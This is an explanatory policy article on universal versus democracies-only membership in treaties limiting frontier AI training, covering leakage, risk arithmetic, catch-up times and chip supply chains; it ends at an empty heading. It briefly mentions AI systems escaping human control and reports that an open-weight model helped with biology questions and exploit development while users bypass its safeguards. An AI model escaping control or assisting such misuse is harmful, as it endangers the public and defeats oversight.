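# Universal or democracies-only membership in agreements to limit catastrophic AI risk

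## What is the conflict between universal membership and democracies-only membership?

An international agreement to limit catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) needs a rule about which states may join. Some governments and researchers want to admit every state, or at least every state able to build dangerous systems, because an accident or attack in one country could harm all the others. Others would admit only democracies, or let only democracies write the rules, because they do not trust authoritarian governments to keep their promises or to share control of the technology. The two sides disagreed publicly in 2023, when the United Kingdom invited China to the first AI Safety Summit.

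### The Bletchley invitation

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. In September The Independent quoted the foreign secretary, James Cleverly, defending China's invitation on the grounds that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks if it excluded one of the leading nations in the field. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, wrote to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, asking him to withdraw the invitation. In her letter, quoted in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023), she wrote that Beijing treats AI as a means of state control and that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit. Sunak answered in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers.

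The invitation was in tension with British policy on China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that the government had called China an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge" and had shut the Chinese company Huawei out of the country's 5G network, but the paper cautiously favoured involving China. While officials were still deciding whom to invite, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in the Taipei Times that an approach that excluded China would have limited effect, but that including China would prevent the summit from addressing governments' use of AI to watch their own citizens and other controversial subjects that concern democracies.

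As a compromise, Sunak's government planned to include Chinese officials on the first day and keep the second for "like-minded" countries. On the first day, China joined 27 other countries and the European Union in endorsing *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. On the second, ten governments and the EU met leading AI companies to plan the testing of new models. China had no part in that planning, and the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from the session, does not list it among the participants. However, according to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), China's vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, did sit in closed-door meetings of government leaders that day, which nobody acknowledged publicly at the time.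 Not everyone would call the group that planned the tests strictly democratic, since it included Singapore, where one party has governed since 1959.

### Parties, non-parties and leakage

A catastrophic-risk regime is a harder case than the Bletchley Declaration, which created no legal duties. Such a regime is a set of international rules to prevent a harm large enough to reach states that had no part in causing it. States that have bound themselves to the agreement are called parties, and all others are non-parties. For AI, most proposals would restrain frontier training, which means training models at or near the highest capability reached so far, a threshold that rises as models improve.

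Leakage is restricted activity that continues in, moves to or grows in states outside an agreement. Suppose forty states forbid training runs above a certain size. Leakage occurs if a laboratory in another state continues to do such runs, or if a company moves such a run there from one of the forty.

Fear of leakage leads to the universality requirement, the claim that a regime works only if it binds all states, or all capable states. Diplomats would need to persuade far fewer states under the second version, since only a few of the nearly two hundred can train frontier models. Democratic exclusivity is the opposing policy of letting only democracies join, or letting only democracies vote on the rules.

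### How leaving autocracies out could defeat the agreement

The argument for the universality requirement runs as follows.

1. The harm crosses borders. An engineered virus, a self-spreading cyberattack or an AI system beyond human control would not stay in the country where it began. China and the other Bletchley signatories agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature".
2. Outsiders can cause it. Frontier training takes chips, electricity and engineers, and some autocracies have all of them. Copying a finished model takes much less. Bremmer and Suleyman (2023), in *The AI power paradox*, point to Meta's Llama-1, which leaked onto the internet within days of its debut.
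3. Exclusion leaves outsiders legally free to do so. Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, and an excluded state has no chance to consent.
4. A regime that excludes capable autocracies therefore fails, however well its parties behave.

Ian Bremmer, the political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran Inflection AI, see little use in regulating AI in some countries if other countries leave it unregulated. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), they add that a single defection could let a dangerous model escape, so they want a regime that is easy to join and hard to leave. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) similarly concludes that AI governance must "span the globe to be effective".

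The weak step in the argument is the inference from legal freedom to failure. A non-party may hold back for its own reasons, or other states may deny it the necessary chips. Strictly, the premises also apply only to states that could do the damage. A country with no large data centres does little harm by staying outside, at least until a developer decides to build there. Bradford expected some actors to exploit gaps in some markets in this way, offsetting good rules elsewhere. That possibility lends some support to the stronger version of the requirement, though how much depends on how easily frontier training can move.

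### How letting autocracies in could defeat it

Supporters of democracies-only membership can accept that AI harms cross borders and that non-members can cause them. Their argument starts with what happens after an autocracy signs.

1. An agreement restrains only the states that keep it. A signature from a government that goes on training in secret protects nobody, and it may mislead the other parties into thinking themselves safe.
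2. Autocracies are less likely to keep it and harder to catch. They lack the free press, opposition parties and independent courts that might expose a breach from within. Truss cited China's "cavalier attitude to international law".
3. Sharing power with them is itself dangerous. A vote lets an autocracy block or dilute the rules, and a seat at technical meetings shows it how far its rivals have got. One Conservative MP who welcomed the Bletchley invitation still saw a risk that China would "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing".
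4. A regime that admits capable autocracies therefore fails, because honest parties slow down while dishonest ones catch up or pull ahead.

Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, expressed a version of the distrust premise in *Why China’s Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023). He said that American diplomats try to keep common concerns such as climate, space debris and biological risks separate from the wider rivalry, but find that China keeps subordinating these concerns to it. Taking part in safety talks might also buy Beijing time to work on its own AI. Another argument for small groups does not depend on distrust of China. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, observe that clubs such as the G7 often set policy faster because their members already agree on much.

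A government that would break the treaty as a party would do the same training outside it, with no inspectors to deceive and no breach to answer for. Distrust on its own is therefore a reason to demand verification, and it becomes a reason for exclusion only if joining gives the cheat something it would otherwise lack, such as restraint by its rivals, technical knowledge or a veto. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also told Henshall that rivals can cooperate on common interests without mending their relations, as Washington and Moscow did to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

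Both arguments can be sound. Capable autocracies could ruin an agreement they join by cheating or obstructing it, but excluding them could also ruin it if the AI development it restricts moves to their countries.

### What a member owes, decides and receives

A member of a treaty may take on duties, vote on the rules, or receive benefits, and the treaty can assign these separately. The conflict between universal and democracies-only membership is different for each.

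The argument for universal membership is strongest for duties, because leakage depends on which states accept limits on frontier training and keep to them. Here the dispute is more about inspection than admission, since defenders of exclusivity have little reason to object if an autocracy promises to train nothing above an agreed threshold. They fear relying on that promise, because democracies might hold back their own laboratories in return and learn too late that the autocracy had carried on.

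The arguments weigh against giving autocracies a vote, however. An autocracy that obeys the rules limits leakage whether or not it helped to write them, so the need for universal coverage is not a direct reason to give it a vote, while the concern that it could veto or dilute the rules applies in full. But a state can refuse duties that others drafted. *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* records a discussion that the research centre GovAI held before the Bletchley summit. It reports a concern that China would be more inclined to reject principles that Western states began to craft without its input, though one participant opposed inviting China at all.

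Benefits might include test results, safety techniques, technical help, and access to advanced models and chips. Offering them is the obvious way to persuade a reluctant state to join, but some could also increase the danger, because chips given as a reward for good behaviour can be used to train the next frontier model. Chinese officials treat access as part of the bargain. In *Rules or barriers?*, published in the state-run *Beijing Review*, Liang (2023) attacked the idea of a "democratic values" test for leading AI development and quoted Wu's statement at Bletchley that all countries "have equal rights to develop and use AI". Drexel took Wu's speech to allude to American export controls, which Washington had tightened on 17 October, two weeks before the summit, to stop sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China.

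In November 2023, China endorsed the shared statement of risks, but it was not in the group that planned joint testing and it faced new limits on the hardware.

### Who belongs to what in late 2026

No existing body binds states to limit frontier training, so current arrangements show how states tend to set membership, not how a working regime operates. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) sorts these arrangements into two groups. In restricted multilateralism, a limited set of states cooperates under common principles. Universal multilateralism runs through the United Nations (UN), where every member state may take part. The participation figures below for the restricted bodies date from 2023 to mid-2025, and some will have grown since.

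| Body or instrument | Who may take part | Participation |
|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly resolutions on AI | Every UN member | 193 states |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | Every member of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | All members at adoption |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Every UN member, with companies, academics and civil society | First meeting in July 2026 |
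| AI summit declarations | States that the host invites | 28 countries and the EU at Bletchley; more than 60 countries in Paris in 2025, with China but without the US and UK |
| AI Recommendation of the OECD, a body of mostly rich economies | Members, plus others that choose to adhere | 38 members and 9 others |
| Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process, which issued AI guidelines | States that support the process | 54 states and the EU |
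| Council of Europe convention on AI | European members, with a route for other states | 46 members, the observers and 6 other states in the drafting |
| EU AI Act; NATO's AI strategy | Members only | EU and NATO members |

Natorski finds that the restricted frameworks that existed before they took up AI admit members mainly on the basis of economic standing or geography, and that several of them invite outsiders to sign up to their commitments. The Friends Group includes Vietnam and Laos, both one-party states. Selective membership is therefore common, but requiring members to be democracies is much less so. For frontier AI, such a requirement exists mostly in proposals, including those by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for a leading coalition of democracies.

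The UN's role in AI governance has grown quickly this year. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI held its first meeting on 3 March, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covered its early findings on 1 July. Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) reported that the two-day Global Dialogue opened in Geneva the following week. New co-chairs are preparing a second dialogue. The panel provides evidence and the dialogue provides a forum for discussion, but neither has the power to forbid an AI training run.

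Universal membership has not produced agreement either. Natorski records that Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus, among others, have steadily opposed AI resolutions in the UN General Assembly. Two resolutions passed without a vote, one promoted by the United States and one by China, but they led to separate "groups of friends" of around 70 and 80 countries. The rivalry has since spread to new organisations outside the UN, notably China's World AI Cooperation Organization and Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

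How few states take part in the selective initiatives is clearest from a count by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI in September 2024. It took seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN:

- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- the drafting group for the Council of Europe convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
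- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the ministerial declaration from the Seoul summit (2024)

Seven countries were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Another 118, about 61 per cent of UN members, were party to none. They included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. All 29 members of the group made up of Western Europe and its allies were party to at least one.

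"Party" here means that a government endorsed a text or, for the convention, joined the drafting, which is much weaker than accepting a legal duty. The figure of seven also reflects the sample, because only G7 members could have joined a G7 statement. The figure of 118 is more useful, but as a measure of who has had a voice. It is a poor measure of leakage, because most of those states are nowhere near frontier training, and China, the country at the centre of the Bletchley dispute, is not one of them.

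## How does frontier AI training escape an agreement that leaves states outside?

Some of the work an AI treaty would restrict already happens in states that might be left outside it, above all China. More could move there if companies or researchers relocate, or if developers rent computing power there. Some also spreads without anyone moving, because methods and finished models are easy to transfer. Parties can also leave the treaty because of competition from states outside it.

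### Training that carries on or moves abroad

In the simplest case, laboratories in states outside the agreement carry on as before. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) advocates halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks. Its Technical Governance Team argues that a single incautious project outside the agreement could cancel out the restraint of every state that joined.

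An agreement that left China out would leave out many AI projects. Gul (2026) writes in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among three companies, whereas dozens of Chinese companies build competitive models. One of them, the food-delivery company Meituan, released LongCat 2.0 in June after training it entirely on Chinese chips. Most of these firms trail the best American laboratories, but other governments could not stop frontier training in China by reaching an understanding with one or two companies.

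A treaty can also push training into non-party states. A company that may not do a training run at home can open a subsidiary in one of these states, install chips there and do the run legally. The drafters of the ozone treaty feared that chemical makers would move their factories in a similar way. Setting up abroad takes time. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites about four months for the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date and 12 months for the fastest one planned at gigawatt scale, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

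Researchers can move quickly to states outside the agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research, so even a few emigrants could strengthen a weak programme. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also worries that a party might secretly place forbidden research with a friendly non-party, beyond the reach of inspectors.

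A laboratory in a party state can train a model in a non-party state without moving there. It can rent computing in a data centre, log in to send its code and data, and download the trained model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Limits on data centres on the party's own soil would not cover this training, so the law would have to bind the party's companies wherever they operate, and regulators would have to find out about it. A laboratory in a non-party state could also rent computing inside a party state. Anthropic warned in May 2026 against China using American computing to win in AI.

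### Methods and models that spread

A limit on computing becomes easier to evade each year, even if nobody outside the agreement buys another chip, because better algorithms reduce the computing that a given capability requires. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the requirement falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3,300 next year and 41 in five years. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the requirement about sevenfold, or around two years of ordinary progress.

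Published models spread even faster. The developer of an open-weight model releases its weights, the numbers that training produced, so that anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. No treaty can recall a model once it is online. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that users who run an open-weight model themselves can also get around the developer's safeguards.

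Outsiders can copy the abilities of closed models through distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, said in July that virtually all of China's leading laboratories were distilling American models, and that Anthropic was closing millions of accounts a week that helped them do it (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic was asking for tighter export controls, so it had an interest in the claim. Distillation can bring a developer outside a treaty most of the way to the parties' frontier but, on its own, not far past it.

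### Competition that draws parties out

Companies in member states submit to inspections and forgo larger models, while companies outside can sell cheaper or more capable products to the same customers. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects the disadvantaged companies to lobby their governments against joining. Member governments also have to pay to monitor non-members. This expense is hardest on small states and is highest at the beginning, when there are many non-members to monitor and few members to share the work.

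This kind of price competition already exists without a treaty. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the model cost 40 per cent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a widely used comparison of text models, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). If a treaty had frozen American models at that level, customers would have had good reason to switch.

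Leakage can then accelerate, because each state that leaves puts its laboratories outside the agreement and makes leaving more attractive to the rest. A party that believes it is close to superintelligence may also gamble on building it before anyone can intervene, and others that doubt they can stop that party may abandon the treaty to compete.

### Why the carbon leakage ratio misleads

Climate economists' standard measure of how much a policy pushes emissions abroad is carbon leakage, the rise in emissions outside a group of states divided by the cut inside it. If the group cuts 100 million tonnes and factories elsewhere emit 15 million tonnes more as a result, leakage is 15 per cent, and the world still emits 85 million tonnes less. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the policy reduces total damage as long as leakage is below 100 per cent.

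The same calculation can be misleading for AI. Suppose the parties cancel ten training runs and one of those runs moves to a non-party. Leakage is 10 per cent, which would be a good result for a climate agreement, but the run that moved could cause the entire catastrophe the parties wanted to prevent. The leakage rate also excludes training that outsiders would have done anyway. If China stayed outside the treaty and trained the same models it would have trained without one, the rate would be zero. And if the rate is based on total computing, a thousand small, harmless runs can count for as much as one enormous run beyond the frontier.

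### Is protection from AI a weakest-link good?

If one project can cause a catastrophe on its own, the total amount of training may matter less than the conduct of the least careful developer. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described an island where each resident builds a stretch of sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising the wall elsewhere doesn't help. Flood protection there is a weakest-link good, a shared benefit whose level depends on the least careful contributor. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applied the idea to international problems such as smallpox. As long as the virus survived in one country, the others had to keep up their defences.

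Simple arithmetic suggests that an agreement could achieve a lot without stopping every AI project. If ten projects each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 per cent. If eight of the projects stop, it falls to 2.0 per cent. Nobody knows the true risk of any project, so these figures are only illustrative, but when the risks are small, removing four-fifths of the projects removes about four-fifths of the danger. The remaining risk accumulates to 18 per cent over ten years, compared with 63 per cent if all ten projects continue.

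How much an agreement reduces risk depends on which projects stop. If three American laboratories halted while ten Chinese ones carried on, each with the same 1 per cent yearly risk, the total would fall only from 12.2 to 9.6 per cent. Careful developers are also more likely to join than careless ones. Suppose that eight careful projects carry a risk of 0.5 per cent each and two careless ones 3 per cent each, for the same total of 9.6 per cent. If the careful eight sign and stop, the total falls to 5.9 per cent, a much smaller reduction than if all ten projects were equally risky.

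The remaining projects may also become more dangerous. If two outsiders start racing to overtake the halted leaders, and the risk from each rises to 5 per cent, the total is 9.8 per cent, which cancels the reduction in risk from the halt. The break-even point is about 4.9 per cent each. The MIRI Technical Governance Team expects something like this, with cautious states slowing down while reckless ones continue. But having fewer rivals might make the outsiders less hurried, since much of the present hurry comes from competition with the companies that would have stopped.

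Partial coverage loses much of its value under two conditions. The first is that the projects' risks are linked. If all ten projects use the same training method and it has a hidden flaw, they will tend to fail together. In the extreme case, the total risk is 1 per cent whether there are ten projects or two, so stopping eight gains nothing. The second is that each project is very dangerous. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of causing catastrophe, ten projects make it all but certain, but two still make it 99 per cent likely. The MIRI team believes that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction, so in its view nearly every project has to stop. Someone who puts the risk of each project at 1 per cent has much more reason to welcome partial coverage. The disagreement over universal membership is therefore partly about how dangerous a single project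 is.

Deliberate misuse is closer to a weakest-link problem than accidents are, because an attacker can choose which model to use. Strict safeguards on nine models are of little use if a tenth is capable enough and will help. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, and never refused to develop software exploits when working as an agent. A single outsider that publishes its models can therefore undo much of what the parties achieve against misuse, once those models are capable enough to be dangerous.

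### How far China is behind

If the parties to an agreement lead in AI, they have some time before outsiders can do the same damage. Estimates of the American lead over China, the nearest rival, differ by method. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

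Government tests in 2026 gave similar figures. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. In July, it judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier, in December. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched an American model only four months older.

Kimi K3 followed in July and beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios declared that China had erased the American lead. But the model trailed in hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, it never achieved the most serious kind of exploit in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so about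 20 times.

Stanford University's AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026), goes furthest and calls the gap "effectively closed", because the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March. That figure compares test scores, which bunch together as models approach the top, and does not measure how long a Chinese laboratory would need to catch up. In July, Chhabra put the gap at six to nine months. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Six to nine months is a reasonable summary of the gap in general ability, though all of these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

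### How long outsiders would take to catch up

The lag was measured while both sides were improving. If the parties to the agreement stopped, how long an outsider took to catch up would depend on how fast it could keep improving.

Let *f* be the outsider's share of the effective compute at the parties' frozen frontier. Effective compute is the amount of computing used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so an outsider can raise it with more chips or with better methods. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, the outsider has *f* × *g*ᵗ after *t* years. It catches up when that product reaches 1, so

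t = ln(1/f) / ln(g)

Suppose an outsider has a hundredth of the frontier's effective compute. If each year its computing grows fourfold and its algorithms become three times as efficient, *g* is 12 and it catches up in 1.9 years. If it can't obtain more computing and only its algorithms improve, *g* is 3 and it needs 4.2 years. These numbers are illustrative. The table replaces *f* with more recent estimates, but its training figures are for 2025 models because developers seldom disclose how much computing they use.

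| Outsider's share of the frontier (*f*) | Where the share comes from | Years to catch up if *g* = 12 | Years to catch up if *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/119 | Training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking against xAI's Grok 4 | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| 1/100 | Illustrative | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 1/16 | Training compute of Kimi K2 Thinking against OpenAI's GPT-5 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| 1/9 | All AI computing in China against all in the US, 2026 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
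| 1/3.5 | Worked back from a six-month lag at *g* = 12 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

The training figures come from Epoch AI, which labels those for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The nine-to-one ratio comes from *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026).

The bottom row is probably the best guide to China because it starts from measured ability. The training figures measure raw computing, which is a poor stand-in for effective compute. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index and Grok 4 scored 147, with overlapping margins of error, although the Chinese model used less than a hundredth of the computing. Parrack's ratio covers whole countries, including chips that only serve customers. By the bottom row's estimate, if China could add no computing at all, a six-month lead would last a little over 13 months.

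The growth rate, *g*, affects catch-up time more than the outsider's starting share does. Halving that share delays the outsider by only three months at *g* = 12, while cutting *g* from 12 to 3 more than doubles the catch-up time, whatever the share. This is the main reason to consider chip denial. But the threefold annual improvement in algorithms is a historical average, and progress may now be faster. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the speed of advances since roughly the summer as a reason to slow down. If algorithms alone improved sixfold a year, the catch-up time would fall from 13 months to about eight.

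The formula can also be wrong in the other direction, because it gives the time to reach the frontier, which may differ from the time to reach danger. If catastrophe required ten times the effective compute of the frozen frontier, an outsider would need almost another year at *g* = 12 and another two at *g* = 3. But if somebody stole or published a frontier model, *f* would jump to 1 at once and the head start would disappear.

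### Published estimates

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably reach their level in a couple of years. They base both estimates on 2025 data on how far each country's models trailed the leader, and they add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence.

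Treating the followers' lag as the time they need to catch up assumes that they keep their pace after the leaders stop. They might slow down, since they would have no new American models to learn from. Chhabra thought the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months if Chinese firms had not distilled American models. However, a halt on training would not by itself end distillation, because companies could keep selling access to their existing models.

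The estimate of a couple of years for third countries looks less secure. In Epoch AI's data, Mistral Medium 3, which the French company Mistral released in May 2025, scored about the same as Anthropic's flagship model from October 2024. One score with a wide margin of error is weak evidence, but it suggests the next developer in line could be closer than Scher and colleagues assume.

Whether six months or two years is enough depends on what the parties want the time for. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international deal. Parrack is less worried about a slowdown by the United States alone, arguing that its advantage in computing matters more than a few months of research. A country that slows down on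 its own keeps its chips and can speed up again without first having to leave a treaty.

Finke proposes a withdrawal clause to address the risk that a state outside the agreement will train frontier AI. In Finke's scenario, the NATO countries and China have agreed to limit the computing used in training, and a non-party that was far behind has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. Finke argues that the signatories should be free to respond before it opens, and recommends four months' notice of withdrawal because the fastest such project so far took about that long. That is fairly short compared with other treaties, at the 28th percentile of a sample of 86.

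Without an explicit withdrawal clause, a party might try to leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which in narrow circumstances allows withdrawal after a fundamental change that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks a non-party gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories would likely count as such a change. But anyone negotiating an AI treaty today would foresee that possibility, so the argument would be hard to use and an explicit clause is more valuable.

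The four-month figure depends on building times staying as they are and on signatories having no reliable way to predict or prevent new computing outside the agreement. It is also cautious, because the outsider would still have to train its model after finishing the data centre. But the same clause would let a large party leave in four months by citing a distant rival's data centre. The draft agreement from the MIRI Technical Governance Team would instead make withdrawal take 12 months, during which the departing state would have to help disable its own large chip clusters.

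## How many states, and which ones, must join at the start?

To start, an agreement to limit frontier training needs only its critical participants, the states without which it cannot achieve its purpose. A state may be critical because its companies train frontier models or because it has a large share of the world's AI computing. A state with no frontier laboratory may also be critical if it makes something that advanced chips require. The United States is critical for all three reasons. China has frontier models and a good deal of the computing, and is trying to build an advanced chip industry.

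### Who has the computing

About nine-tenths of the world's AI computing is in the United States and China. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a chart by the bank MUFG based on data from Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States 75 per cent, China 15 per cent, the European Union less than 5 per cent and everyone else about 5 per cent. Germany, France and Japan once led in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 they played only marginal roles in AI.

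China's share is smaller in newer data. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which traces chips through customs records and estimates of domestic production, finds that 72 per cent of new AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, reports that the American share rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the chips by number, but many were weaker models. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the 60 or so giant AI data centres Epoch AI counted in July were in China.

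The country where a chip sits does not always control it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that foreign companies own some of a country's clusters, and that customers abroad can use many of them through cloud services. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An American law that bound these companies everywhere would cover their data centres in countries that had not signed the treaty. Those countries' signatures therefore matter less than the number of data centres they host would suggest.

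A small share of the world's AI computing power can still be dangerous, because the total is so large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put the total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, growing 3.3-fold a year. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip that Nvidia began to ship in 2022. xAI, which trained Grok 4, had roughly 660,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or about 3 per cent of the world's stock by Epoch AI's estimate. A state could therefore have only a few per cent of the world's computing power and still have enough for a serious AI laboratory.

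### Who makes the chips

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and its hardest steps take place almost entirely in democracies. The table draws on Scher and colleagues, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*, and a September 2026 Epoch AI study of Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips.

| Step | Who dominates it | Where they are based | China's position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Huawei's newest chip has about half the processing speed of the H100 |
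| Making the processor | TSMC, with about 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced | Taiwan | The best process at SMIC, the leading Chinese manufacturer, fits half as many transistors into the same area |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest transistors | ASML, the only maker | Netherlands | Export controls block purchases, and Chinese machines are unlikely before 2030 |
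| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and United States | Two generations behind |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | Taiwan | Huawei needs large gains here to meet its own targets |

Because an outsider needs every one of these steps, a coalition has to withhold only one that the outsider cannot replace, and lithography is the best candidate. An agreement could probably start more safely without France, which has Mistral, than without the Netherlands, which has no comparable AI company but makes the most advanced lithography machines.

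Taiwan is harder to include because most governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement under the nuclear regime. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

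China also has some leverage. It has about 90 per cent of the rare earths that chip-making requires and supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers buy, according to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*. But a rupture would hurt China more. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as America's.

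### What chip denial can do without China

Democracies can therefore keep advanced chips, and the machines that make them, from states outside an agreement (chip denial) without China's consent. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) call for a coalition of democracies built around computing, and think that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead.

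A country with no chip industry could be denied almost all AI chips, but denial works more slowly against China, where Huawei makes its own. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output would be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and that share could fall to around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory alone.

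China is stronger than those percentages suggest. Huawei should produce 880,000 H100-equivalents this year, more than xAI's entire stock at the end of last year. Not all of them will go to training, and Huawei's immature software wastes some of their computing power, but a government that wanted one frontier project could supply it from domestic production. Meituan has already trained LongCat 2.0 on domestic chips. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share.

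Denying China chips does delay its catching up. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so Huawei's output would add about 44 per cent in a year. By the formula for catch-up times, a six-month American lead would then last about ten months after a halt, compared with 13 if China could add no chips.

China could also become a second supplier of chips. Huawei can't make enough to satisfy its customers at home, but by the end of the decade it might have some to spare for other states that refused to join. A democracies-only agreement could therefore start without most of the world's autocracies and lose little, except in the case of China, whose absence would do more harm each year.

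### A coalition that tolerates outsiders

The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns about reckless outsiders, but it thinks a treaty can work while some states refuse to sign, because outsiders without chips cannot do much. If the United States, China and the main chip suppliers all joined, almost nobody else could build frontier AI, and the coalition could watch the few who tried.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Inspectors would have to approve runs above 10²² operations. Within 120 days, each party would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility, and monitors would track new chips from the factory to such a facility. States that did not join would keep the chips they already had, which Scher and colleagues expect to wear out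 or become obsolete.

Scher and colleagues calculate that a training run on 16 H100s, the limit, would take two years to reach the banned size. At the same rate, 10,000 of them would take 28 hours. The ban starts well below the level the team considers dangerous with present methods, but those 10,000 chips could still complete a run 500 times the banned size in about 19 months. Denial therefore has to keep outsiders' stocks in the thousands of chips or lower for years.

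#### Inducements and trade penalties

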